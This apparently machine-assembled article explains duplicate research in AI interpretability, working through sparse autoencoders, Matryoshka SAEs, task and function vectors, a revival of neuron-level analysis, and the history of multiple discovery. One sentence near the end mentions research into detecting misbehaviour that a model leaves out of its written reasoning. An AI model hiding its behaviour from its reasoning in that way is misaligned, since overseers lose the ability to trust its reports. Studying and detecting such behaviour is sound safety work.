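# Duplicate Research in AI Interpretability: How to Recognise It and When a Parallel Method Is Worth Pursuing

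## What duplicate research is and why interpretability produces it

Duplicate research is work in which separate teams reach the same result or build essentially the same tool. In September 2023, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues posted a paper that used a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network, to split a language model's internal activity into interpretable pieces. About three weeks later, Anthropic published a study using nearly the same method, which its researchers had developed independently.

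Both teams work in interpretability, the research that explains a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. The field's day-to-day work helps explain why their research overlapped.

### What interpretability researchers do

Developers train a neural network instead of writing its rules. Training sets millions or billions of numbers inside the network, and the finished system does things that its developers cannot trace to any line of code. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) say that understanding such a system means knowing its mechanisms well enough to predict its behaviour, even on unfamiliar inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal with it. They describe much of the work as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, guess what each part does and test the guess. Researchers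 worked out, for example, that one small network had learned to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) with Fourier transforms, which treat numbers as waves, rather than with the simple carries people would use.

Interpretability researchers work with activations, the numbers a network computes at some internal point while processing an input. Single neurons are the obvious place to start, since each supplies one of those numbers. Sharkey and colleagues give the usual reason to look beyond neurons, which is that researchers kept finding ones that respond to several unrelated things.

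A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is one answer to that problem. It rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned set. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a table of weights, adds a constant to each result and replaces negative results with zero. Each resulting number is the strength of one latent, a unit that is either off or on for a given input. Its decoder holds one direction for each latent. It multiplies each direction by its latent's strength, then adds the results and a constant offset to make a copy of the original activation.

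Training adjusts both halves to keep down a loss, a score of how badly the SAE is doing. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), an informal bulletin from the company's interpretability team, uses this one, averaged over the training data:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

Here x is the activation and x̂ is the copy, so the first term is the reconstruction error. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which multiplies the strength fᵢ of each latent by the length of its direction dᵢ and adds up the products. The researcher chooses the weight λ.

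Take a toy activation of three numbers, (3.1, 10, 7.8), and an SAE with six latents and no offset. Suppose the encoder leaves four latents at zero, puts latent A at strength 5 and puts latent B at strength 10. A's direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and B's is (0, 0.6, 0.8), both of length 1. The decoder then computes

5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 10 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (3, 10, 8).

The squared error is 0.1² + 0² + 0.2² = 0.05. With λ = 1 the penalty is 15, which makes the loss 15.05. A third latent pointing in exactly the right direction could remove the remaining 0.05 of error, but it would add about 0.22 to the penalty, so training discourages it. Lowering both strengths by 0.3 raises the squared error to about 0.26 but reduces the loss to 14.66, because the penalty falls by more than the error rises. SAEs trained this way therefore tend to understate how strongly their latents are on, a fault that researchers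 call shrinkage.

Real SAEs are far bigger. Anthropic trained some with 131,072 latents on a one-layer language model and tried several values of λ. Raising λ from 2 to 10 cut the L0, the average number of latents that are on for an input, from about 100 to about 20, but increased the normalised reconstruction error from 3% to 13%. Choosing λ is a trade-off with no correct setting, which leaves a lot of room for SAEs that differ slightly from one another.

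Researchers also intervene on activations. A steering vector is a direction they add to a model's activations while it writes to change its behaviour. They often compute it as a difference between two averages, such as the average activation over polite replies minus the average over rude ones. Activation patching replaces an activation with one from another input to test how that activation affects the output. For example, a researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and on "The Colosseum is in", then copy one activation from the first run into the second. If the model now answers "Paris", the copied activation carried the location.

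### Three kinds of overlap

The two SAE papers from autumn 2023 were a simultaneous duplicate, meaning that separate teams developed near-identical methods at about the same time without knowing about each other. Near-identical methods compute the same function, or differ only in details that don't change the main result. A literature search cannot prevent this kind of overlap, because there is nothing to find when the second team starts, but talking to other groups earlier might. Once it has happened, it is fair to credit both teams and useful to compare their findings.

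A rediscovery is different because the earlier version was already in print. Whitty (2014) describes an example in *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics*. Michael O'Nan and Leonard Scott independently proved a theorem about groups of permutations in 1979, but most of it was later found in an 1870 book by Camille Jordan. The most likely explanation is that mathematicians had no use for the theorem until a much larger project needed it. In interpretability, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) write in *Mechanistic?* that current work often reinvents the methods of an older research community that was already studying language models. A better literature search would have helped in these cases. If the earlier work is found too late, somebody has to correct the credit and ask what the new version adds. It may add a good deal, or it may only give the earlier work a new name.

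The third kind is the deliberate variant or replication, where a team knows the earlier work and either changes part of it or repeats it to check the result. For example, Anthropic's 2024 training loss is a variant of its 2023 loss. The old version forced every decoder direction to have length 1. The new one lets the lengths vary and includes them in the penalty, which the team considered its most important change. The main question with this kind of overlap is whether the change makes a difference or the original result holds, and teams don't need to apologise for it or settle who was first.

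These labels describe pairs of works, so more than one can apply to a single work. Kepler classified the semiregular tilings of the plane in 1619. Duncan Sommerville classified them again in 1905, as did Alfredo Andreini in 1907. Whitty counts the last two as simultaneous discoveries, and both were also rediscoveries of Kepler's result.

### How normal is it?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed some 150 discoveries and inventions that more than one person had made independently. *Simultaneous Invention* includes two of their examples. Four observers in four countries found sunspots in 1611, and Ogburn and Thomas credited four people with discovering the conservation of energy in 1847.

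The sociologist Robert Merton went much further. Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, argued that discoveries made only once are the unusual ones that need explaining. He hypothesised that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*). Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, proposed that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are working on the same problem. He also noted that people had been rediscovering this idea for centuries.

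Merton also distrusted talk of "wasteful duplication". He allowed that one team may be enough for a routine problem. For hard problems the record is misleading, because historians see the people who succeeded and usually don't know how many others tried and failed. A funder who cuts the field to one team to avoid duplication may also lose the discovery. Even a published finding can go unnoticed in the mass of literature, and a second version gives it another chance of being noticed.

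There are two serious objections to Merton's picture. One is that many of the listed "multiples" were not the same discovery. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, examined energy conservation in 1959 and concluded, in a passage that Whitty quotes, that it was "not really the simultaneous discovery of energy conservation". In his view, the pieces of the theory arrived quickly and in no clear order, and others soon assembled them. Bowler and Morus (2020) add that the supposed discoverers described their findings in several different ways, that the word "energy" came into use for the conserved quantity rather late, and that some of them doubted whether energy was a thing in nature. Ogburn and Thomas listed four discoverers, Kuhn listed twelve pioneers, and *Kuhn Revisited*, a 2026 conference abstract, lists twenty. Counts that differ this much show that the discovery has no clear boundary.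 Whitty suggests looking at smaller units such as single theorems, where it is easier to say what each person proved. Interpretability methods are more like theorems in this respect, since somebody can usually write the two formulas side by side.

The other objection is that a list of multiples proves that they happen but not how often, as Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?*. Measured rates are low. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% had lost a result to a rival at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% had already lost the project they were working on. Clancy puts the risk at about 2.5% per project, assuming that people were on average halfway through. In structural biology from 1999 to 2017, more than one team worked independently on 2.9% of proteins. Duplicates made up around 0.02% of US patents, even counting every formal dispute over who invented something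 first as a true duplicate.

These rates understate how often discoveries would be duplicated "in principle", as Merton put it, because researchers usually drop a project once they learn that the result is out. Still, the rates suggest that the average paper probably has no independent duplicate. Clancy thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people can see will be important, and uncommon for the rest.

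Citation data point the same way. In *Is Science Inevitable?*, Li, Lin and Wu (2025) studied 12,564 highly cited papers from 1900 to 2020 that had displaced their predecessors, meaning that later authors tended to cite the new paper without the older work it drew on. They grouped papers that shared the same most-cited reference. Alan Turing's 1937 paper on computability and Alonzo Church's 1936 paper, for example, are grouped together as replacements for Kurt Gödel's 1931 paper. Li and colleagues read the groups as multiple discoveries and conclude that Merton's core claim holds. That seems a bit strong, since two papers can supersede the same ancestor without making the same discovery. Their data show more convincingly that a great many papers build on a few starting points. Merton's mathematical model had discoveries arriving at random, following a Poisson distribution, which makes large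 groups very rare. Large groups are much more common than that in both the citation data and Merton's own 264 historical cases.

### Why interpretability teams collide

Whitty attributes many mathematical coincidences to an "unlocking" idea. For example, Riemann outlined how to prove the prime number theorem in 1859, and two people completed separate proofs in 1896. In interpretability, the unlocking ideas came mostly in long web posts, first a series by OpenAI researchers from 2020 and then one from Anthropic. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that popular tutorials start the language-model literature in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers begin with the same few readings and the same sense of what is missing.

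The posts often state what is missing. Anthropic's April 2024 bulletin listed shrinkage among the weaknesses of its SAEs, and several teams published competing fixes that year. In the same bulletin, the team sketched a new loss that would also account for how latents affect the model's output, said they might not return to it for some months, and suggested that someone else might like to try it. An invitation like that reaches every group at once, and there is no shared record of who has taken it up.

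It may seem odd to blame shared reading, when the natural suspicion is that teams duplicate each other because they don't communicate. But look at what happened when communication really broke down. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, which cut scientists on the two sides off from each other's journals. Judging by the titles of their papers, they drifted steadily towards different topics. A simultaneous duplicate needs two teams that know the same things and don't know each other's plans, and a field that publishes its ideas openly while keeping its projects private will supply plenty of those. (Separation can still produce rediscoveries, as it did between interpretability's two research communities, because both had the same kind of language model to study.)

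Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine*, found small-scale evidence compatible with this. They looked for papers that brought the same new term into the field in the same year, and 19 of the 22 were independent, with no shared authors and no citations between them. The papers' authors were also no more clustered geographically than other researchers in the field. Painter and colleagues conclude that such work draws on a common pool of knowledge. The evidence is thin because it rests on five keywords, and importing a word like "exome" from genetics is a modest innovation.

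Interpretability researchers also share their equipment. Much of the work uses the same openly available models, such as Pythia, a family of language models that the non-profit EleutherAI released for study. In its bulletin, Anthropic highlights an outside team's project on the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and gives a nearly complete recipe for training an SAE, including the learning rate, the batch size and the starting values of the weights. A researcher with an idea for a better SAE can therefore download a model, copy the recipe and change one line, whereas a structural biologist trying to catch up with a rival has to grow a crystal first.

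Interpretability projects can be short, which gives rivals less time to publish first and should make any single project safer. But when a new post appears, every team that spots the next step can finish it within a few weeks or months, before hearing about the others. The likely result is that fewer rivals publish midway through a project and more teams finish the same work at nearly the same time.

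Fast publication can also reduce duplication or add to it. Anthropic asks readers of its bulletin to treat the contents like preliminary experiments that a colleague shares for a few minutes at a lab meeting, and some of the items were never going to become papers. Such early notice should prevent some duplication. The best measurement comes from patents. According to Clancy, when the US patent office began disclosing applications after 18 months, without waiting for a grant, later applications that infringed on pending ones fell by 5% to 15%. That reduction is useful, but most of the overlap remained. Even when a quick post warns off one team, it gives several others a starting point, which can lead to new duplication.

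The field's growth also makes duplication more likely. Anthropic estimated in April 2024 that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks. Anthropic's own team held 17 of them and had hired 10 people during 2023. A small field can sometimes avoid duplication by coordinating. Whitty notes that where progress in mathematics depends on very advanced techniques, the few people able to use them tend to divide the problems among themselves. But interpretability has mostly relied on simpler techniques, and a large share of its researchers were new. Whitty also quotes the graph theorist Frank Harary, who thought that in a field growing as fast as his own "independent discovery is probably more the rule than the exception". Whitty's explanation is that a young, growing field attracts many capable newcomers,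 who each work out the same basic truths for themselves.

The figure of 50 is out of date, but nobody seems to have published a comparable headcount for 2025 or 2026. The closest thing to an update is the author list of the January 2025 review by Sharkey and colleagues. It covers only the contributors to one paper, but has 29 names from 19 organisations, including AI companies, small non-profits and universities on four continents.

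## Cases of separate teams building nearly the same method

The two SAE papers of autumn 2023 are probably the best-known example of parallel work in interpretability. Three other cases are documented well enough to compare with them: a new kind of SAE in December 2024, a way of extracting tasks from language models in October 2023, and a return to single neurons in autumn 2026. The work overlaps very closely in some of these cases and rather loosely in the single-neuron case.

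### Sparse autoencoders on language models, autumn 2023

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim research report about superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. They proposed using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to separate the concepts, and showed that the method worked on artificial data where they already knew the underlying concepts.

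Cunningham's team took up the proposal, and Sharkey became a co-author of the team's paper. One team member thought that both the team and Anthropic had followed the report, but didn't know how directly it had inspired Anthropic. The same member believed that both groups were pleasantly surprised to learn of each other's work.

Anthropic published its version, *Towards Monosemanticity* by Trenton Bricken and colleagues, on 4 October 2023. It opens with the usual argument against analysing single neurons, which is that many are polysemantic (they respond to unrelated things). The standard example is a neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

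Both teams used the basic SAE design, with a reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty in the loss. Their formulas, in which ReLU stands for replacing negative numbers with zero, differ in two places:

Cunningham's team: x̂ = Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)

Anthropic: x̂ = V ReLU(Wx + b) + c

Anthropic's c is a constant offset in the decoder. The more interesting difference is that Cunningham's team used the same table of weights, W, in the encoder and the decoder, while Anthropic learned two separate tables. With a shared table, known as tied weights, the direction that detects a latent must also be the direction that the latent adds to the copy.

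The toy latents A, (0.6, 0.8, 0), and B, (0, 0.6, 0.8), show why this could matter, because their directions overlap. The activation (3, 10, 8) is 5 of A plus 10 of B. A tied encoder measures A by taking the dot product of the activation with A's own direction, which gives 9.8. The extra 4.8 comes from B. Subtracting a constant 4.8 would fix this example but give the wrong answer whenever B had a different strength. An untied encoder can measure A with the direction (5/3, 0, 0), which gives 5 regardless of B's strength.

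The teams also used different language models and different training runs. Cunningham's team worked on the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Anthropic worked on an MLP layer, the block of neurons inside each layer.

| | Cunningham's team | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | A one-layer model |
| Activations | Residual stream, 512 or 1,024 numbers | MLP layer, 512 numbers |
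| Training data for the SAE | 10 million tokens | 8 billion tokens |
| Latents that never turn on | Left alone | Reset during training |

Anthropic used 800 times as many tokens (the word pieces a language model reads), but more training data doesn't make a different method. The untied weights don't either, if the main result is the one both teams found, that an SAE trained on a language model finds latents people can interpret.

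Cunningham's team and Anthropic also checked their work in similar ways. Both inspected latents by hand and used an automated technique from OpenAI, in which a language model explains what a unit responds to and the researchers score the explanation. They also changed latents to see how the model's predictions changed. When Cunningham's team turned off a latent for apostrophes, the model became less likely to predict the "s" that often follows one. Anthropic found that turning off a latent for Arabic text made the model less likely to continue in Arabic, and that holding it on made the model write Arabic.

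Some experiments appeared in only one of the papers. Cunningham's team measured how many latents it had to patch to change the model's behaviour on a task. Anthropic followed chains of latents from one token to the next. In one chain, a latent that activates on capital letters makes an underscore more likely, and a latent that activates on underscores makes capitals more likely, so together they help the model write names formatted LIKE_THIS.

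After this, more teams worked on SAEs than on any other subject in interpretability. They trained SAEs on larger models and then began to compete over the design. The ProLU, Gated and JumpReLU designs all appeared in 2024.

### Matryoshka SAEs, December 2024

Larger SAEs brought a new problem. Noa Nabeshima trained SAEs of several sizes on a small language model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, which activated on "she", "girl" and female names. An SAE with 1,000 latents had almost the same latent, but it often stayed off for "Lily" and "Sue", which now had their own latents.

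David Chanin and colleagues had named this fault feature absorption in September 2024. A general latent fails to activate on some inputs where it should, and a more specific latent activates instead. The model still represents Lily as female, but that information is now part of the "Lily" latent's direction, so a researcher who looks only at the female latent will miss it.

Sparsity encourages a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to fold a general feature into a more specific one. Suppose the direction (1, 0) means "female" and (0, 1) means whatever is particular to Lily, so the activation for "Lily" is (1, 1). The SAE can copy this activation perfectly either by turning on both latents or by pointing the "Lily" latent at (1, 1) and leaving the "female" latent off. Ordinary training pushes the SAE towards the second option because it uses one latent instead of two.

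A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, changes the loss so that absorption costs something. It puts the latents in order and asks for several copies of each activation, using more of the latents each time:

loss = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖² + other terms

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction that uses only the first m latents, and the sum runs over several values of m. The other terms vary with the design and may include a sparsity penalty.

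In the example, "female" is the first latent and "Lily" is the second, and m is 1 and then 2. With both latents available, either solution reconstructs (1, 1) perfectly. With only the "female" latent, the SAE that keeps the concepts separate produces (1, 0), for a squared error of 1. The SAE with absorption produces (0, 0) because its "female" latent is off, for a squared error of 2. Unless the pressure for sparsity is very strong, keeping the concepts separate is now the better solution. Early latents have to reconstruct the input without relying on later ones, so they tend to learn general concepts, while later latents learn the details.

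Nabeshima posted this method in December 2024. About a week later, Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda posted theirs, which they had developed independently and also called the Matryoshka SAE. The names match partly because both teams had adapted Matryoshka representation learning, a 2022 method by Aditya Kusupati and colleagues for training nested representations of different sizes. Both teams were also trying to fix the problem that Chanin's team had described.

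Nabeshima and Bussmann's team chose the values of m differently. At each training step, Nabeshima used the full SAE size and nine random values. Bussmann's team fixed five sizes in advance, doubling from 2,304 latents to 36,864. The team suspected that fixed groups would make training more stable.

Nabeshima noted that a random cut rarely falls between two neighbouring latents, so one could still absorb part of what the other should represent. With fixed groups, no cut ever falls between two latents in the same group, so the nested loss can't directly prevent absorption between them.

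The teams also kept their latents sparse in different ways. Nabeshima used a penalty based on logarithms. Bussmann's team used BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest latent activations across a batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero, so some tokens can use more latents than others. For an average of 32 latents per token in a batch of 1,000 tokens, it keeps the 32,000 strongest activations. Nabeshima also re-sorted the latents during training to put the most useful ones first, but later lost confidence that this helped.

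Bussmann's team ran the larger test, training on activations from Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about two billion parameters. They measured absorption with a task about the first letters of words. For example, an ordinary SAE might have a latent for "starts with E" that stays off for "elephant". The absorption rate rose with size for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs, reaching about 0.29 for the larger ones, but stayed around 0.03 for Matryoshka SAEs.

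Nabeshima instead compared individual latents across SAEs. In a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents, one latent had a correlation of 0.98 with the female-words latent from the 300-latent SAE. The closest match in an ordinary SAE of the same size activated only on variants of "she".

Both teams found that their SAEs copied activations somewhat less accurately than ordinary SAEs. Nabeshima's often did about as well as an ordinary SAE with 40% as many latents. This gap is partly an artefact of the comparison, since absorption is itself an efficient way to copy an activation with few latents. In the Gemma experiments, the language model's predictions were about as good with either kind of copy. Matryoshka SAEs were better at isolating single concepts, but a test of how well a few latents could classify text gave mixed results, and automated interpretability scores hardly differed.

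A researcher commented under Nabeshima's post that they had been working on something very similar and would publish it the following week. They reported that the method also worked on Gemma-2-2B and with BatchTopK, two questions the post had left open. The researcher offered to collaborate, or at least to coordinate so that the two didn't duplicate each other's next steps, and Nabeshima suggested a call.

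The result was a joint paper by Bussmann, Nabeshima, Adam Karvonen and Nanda, *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2025), which covers both TinyStories and Gemma-2-2B.

In February 2025, Vladimir Zaigrajew, Hubert Baniecki and Przemysław Biecek published a third Matryoshka SAE, this one for CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. It reconstructs each input from the few strongest latents for that input, then from a larger number of the strongest, and so on. Which latents come first therefore depends on the input. Both December methods always start with the same group of latents, so this SAE computes a different function despite sharing their name.

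It is hard to judge whether the later paper was independent. The December posts had been public for more than two months, so the team had time to read them and copy the idea, but work on a full paper could easily have begun before the posts appeared. The shared name is weak evidence of copying because it comes from Kusupati's 2022 method. "Parallel attempt" is a safer description than "simultaneous duplicate".

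### Function vectors and task vectors, October 2023

Eric Todd and colleagues at Northeastern University posted *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* on 23 October 2023. Roee Hendel, Mor Geva and Amir Globerson posted *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* a day later, too soon for either team to have copied the other.

Both papers are about in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", a capable model answers "slow" without being told to give opposites. This effect had been well known since OpenAI's GPT-3 paper of 2020, and activation patching was in wide use by 2023. The obvious experiment was therefore to look for an activation that carries the task and move it to a prompt without examples. The two papers' common starting point was a well-known puzzle and a standard tool, rather than a single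 earlier paper like the interim report on SAEs.

Hendel's team used the simpler procedure:

1. Give the model several examples of a task, followed by a dummy question. The dummy keeps the real question from leaking into the result.
2. Record the residual stream at the final arrow, at one chosen layer. This is the task vector.
3. Give the model only the real question, such as "fast →", and replace the activation at the same place with the task vector.

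The model then usually performs the task. Across 18 tasks, the method kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that the models reached with examples in the prompt. When the examples in the prompt demonstrated one task and the vector came from another, the model tended to perform the vector's task.

Todd's team looked for the attention heads that carry the task. Attention heads move information between tokens by reading from earlier positions and adding to the residual stream. The team first calculated each head's average output over many prompts for a task. Then it gave the model prompts with shuffled answers, which no longer demonstrate the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average from the unshuffled prompts. If the replacement made the right answer more likely, that head was evidently carrying some of the task. The same few heads stood out across many tasks. The team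 summed their average outputs to make the function vector, then added it to the residual stream in new prompts.

Hendel's team took the whole residual stream at one point and used it to overwrite the existing state, while Todd's team took the contributions of a few selected heads and added them to the existing state. The computations differ, so the vectors generally will too. Todd's team also gave some account of where the task comes from, which Hendel's team didn't attempt.

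But Todd's paper starts with a simpler experiment that overlaps much more closely with Hendel's. The team averaged the whole residual stream over prompts that ask for opposites, added the average to a new prompt, and found that this could make the model produce opposites there. This is nearly Hendel's method, apart from the averaging and the adding. Both teams evidently found that one vector can transfer a task to a new prompt. Hendel's team then tested this directly on a range of models, while Todd's team looked for the heads responsible.

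Later researchers generally cite the two papers together, and both names are still in use. Unfortunately, Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues had already used "task vector" in 2022 for the difference between a model's weights before and after training on a task, and people still use it that way too.

### The return to single neurons, autumn 2026

SAEs became popular largely because single neurons seemed too confusing to study. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence, some of which he had helped produce. In 2019, he and Chris Olah, who later led Anthropic's interpretability work, found that a car detector in Inception v1 seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they presented this as a case of superposition. He now says that no later neuron recovers the car from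 that combination, so nothing was hidden there.

The essay also reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as responding to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

Cammarata studied Qwen3-32B, an open language model, and treated the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate "poles". In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The two figures don't measure how much neurons themselves have changed, because the models and tools had both improved since then and the standard for "interpretable" was different. Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on how many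 weak activations he includes and what counts as a single thing.

On 10 November Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on another Qwen model. The team found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations while raising the model's loss by only 2.9%. Using written descriptions of neurons, a second model could distinguish passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. The team also says that some neurons really are polysemantic.

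Anthropic's contribution, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), appeared on 23 November. Shone and Dunlap studied what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. They used the J-lens, which Anthropic had introduced earlier that year to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

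One of their examples is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, that pushes the model's output toward "John". It fires for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, so it looks polysemantic if you consider only its inputs. Cammarata describes a similar neuron for the Titanic, whose apparently unrelated activations often came just before the word "boat". An automated tool had missed the connection because it only used the text before each activation.

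The 90% and the 1% can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is about how many jobs a pole has across all the text that activates it, while Shone and Dunlap's is about whether a neuron adds unrelated concepts at the same moment. The John neuron clearly passes Shone and Dunlap's test, but whether it has one job or two by Cammarata's count depends on how broadly one defines a job. The teams also studied different models. They share the conclusion that researchers gave up on neurons too early, and the idea that a neuron's effects can explain its odd mixture of inputs.

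It is unclear whether Shone and Dunlap worked independently of Cammarata. The teams were separate, and Shone and Dunlap used their own organisation's tools, but Cammarata's essay had been public and widely discussed for more than a month when they published. They released a second post on the same day, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which tested neurons as detectors of harmful text and as steering vectors. Neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers. The amount of work in the two posts suggests that the project began before the essay appeared, though this is weaker evidence than it would have been a few years ago, because AI agents can now run many of the experiments.

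This line of work predates Cammarata's essay. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE latents, and used them to trace how a model produces its answers. Tigges and colleagues list research on neurons going back to 2021 and present their own work as a continuation of it. Even if the autumn teams worked independently, they could draw on the same several years of literature. They reached similar conclusions by different methods, which makes this a weaker example of duplication than the other three.

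It also drew much more disagreement. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* includes three critical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda, from the second Matryoshka team, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. All three responded before Goodfire's technical paper came out.

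inneratom-ai (2026) soon tested part of that paper on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. It allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured what share of its neurons each model had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, so larger models were sparser by that measure, but the number of neurons needed for each token rose about twentyfold. Goodfire's model had needed only 7.8%, although it has a different design that sends each token through just a few of its many sub-networks. These results limit how far the sparsity finding generalises, but they don't test whether a neuron has one main job.

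Meanwhile, Anthropic's main interpretability team was putting less effort into breaking models down into their components. Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December that the team had shifted over the previous year towards work that could help with AI safety immediately or within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning.

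### What the cases share, and which cases are missing

In all four cases, the teams started from the same public material. The SAE teams probably drew on one report, and the Matryoshka SAE teams had a known fault and a known training method that suited it. The task-vector teams had a famous puzzle and a standard experiment. The neuron researchers were answering objections that were well known in the field, some of which came from Cammarata's own earlier work.

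The teams mostly agreed on the central idea but used different models, amounts of data and tests. This makes sense if the idea came from shared reading and the other choices depended on the resources each team had. Anthropic could train on 8 billion tokens, for example, while Nabeshima had a small TinyStories model. These differences made each pair of papers more informative than two copies would have been, but they also made it hard to tell which version worked better, because the teams had rarely run the same test on the same model.

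Four cases can't show how often any of this happens. They are on record because both teams finished and published, and in most cases somebody pointed out the overlap. A team that sees its idea in someone else's post and drops the project, or quietly turns its paper into a study of something else, usually leaves no trace. Other overlaps may have been published under two different names, with nobody having read both papers closely enough to notice.

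The unreported cases probably also ended worse. Researchers have more reason to write about a collision that ended in a friendly comparison or a joint paper than to announce that they lost four months of work. Bussmann's team was about a week from publishing when Nabeshima's post appeared. If the team had been three months away, it might well have stopped, and the only evidence of a second Matryoshka SAE would have been a comment under Nabeshima's post.

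## Finding out whether a method already exists

A research team can catch many rediscoveries by searching before it builds anything. Such a search has five steps:

1. Write the idea as an objective and an operation, without using its name.
2. Look for that description in older fields.
3. Search forums, workshop papers and code as well as arXiv, the site where most AI researchers post their papers.
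4. Ask the people most likely to be working on the same thing.
5. Repeat the search before running expensive experiments, and again before publishing.

### Why names mislead

The objective is what the method should achieve, and the operation is what it computes. An SAE's objective is to rebuild a list of numbers accurately from a few parts, and its operation is to write the list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. A neuroscientist or signal-processing engineer would recognise this description, which doesn't mention language models or latents, as sparse coding, an idea from the 1990s. Saphra and Wiegreffe list seven papers on sparse encoding that language researchers wrote between 2018 and 2023. In one of them, Anant Subramanian and colleagues trained SAEs on word embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for individual words, to make the embeddings easier to interpret.

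Activation patching has an even more confusing history. In 2020 Jesse Vig and colleagues used it to study gender bias. They gave a language model the words "The nurse said that", replaced a neuron's activation with its value for "The man said that", and measured how much more likely "he" became as the next word. They called the method causal mediation analysis, a term from causal inference. Atticus Geiger and colleagues also used patching in 2020, and later called it an interchange intervention. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues used a version called causal tracing in the ROME paper, on editing the facts a model has learned.

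Neel Nanda's popular guide to the field credited activation patching to the ROME paper. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that Vig's and Geiger's teams had used it two years before that paper. This mistake is easy to make because a search for only "activation patching" is unlikely to find papers that use other names for the method.

Five older fields are worth searching for most interpretability ideas:

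| What the method does | Where to look for older versions |
|---|---|
| Writes an activation as a sum of a few learned directions | Sparse coding |
| Swaps an internal value and measures the effect on the output | Causal inference |
| Separates concepts that a network has mixed together | Disentanglement |
| Trains a small classifier to read information from activations | Probing |
| Turns a network's behaviour or weights into a readable program | Program synthesis |

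Even if a paper from an unfamiliar field describes a different method, it provides terms for the next search. Its references and the papers that cite it lead to earlier and later work. Small components of a method are also worth searching for. For example, ProLU, a 2024 SAE design, had a 2014 forerunner under another name.

### Casper's charge of reinvention

In a series of forum posts in 2023, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper accused his own community of overlooking much earlier work, writing that it had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of research. He had often heard colleagues advise newcomers to start projects and not spend much time reading. In an interpretability survey he had co-written, only four of 21 subsections drew substantially on the safety community's work.

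One of Casper's main examples was superposition. Machine-learning researchers had studied a similar problem under the name "entanglement" since at least 2012, and had developed many methods for making different units represent different things. In 2016 Sanjeev Arora's group at Princeton used the word "superposition" for the way a word's several meanings combine in its embedding. The group recovered the separate meanings with sparse coding, seven years before the two SAE papers of autumn 2023. Chris Olah's group took up the subject in 2017 and 2020, and Casper complained that its papers barely engaged with the entanglement literature. He acknowledged that the group seemed to know that literature and that a 2022 paper discussed it much more thoroughly.

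Another example was contrast-consistent search, which Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. It trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Nobody has to label the statements. The probe sees each one in two opposite versions, such as "Paris is in France: yes" and "Paris is in France: no", and training minimises

loss = (p₁ + p₂ − 1)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

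where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities it assigns to the two versions. The first term pushes the probabilities to add up to 1. The second stops the probe from giving both versions a probability of 0.5.

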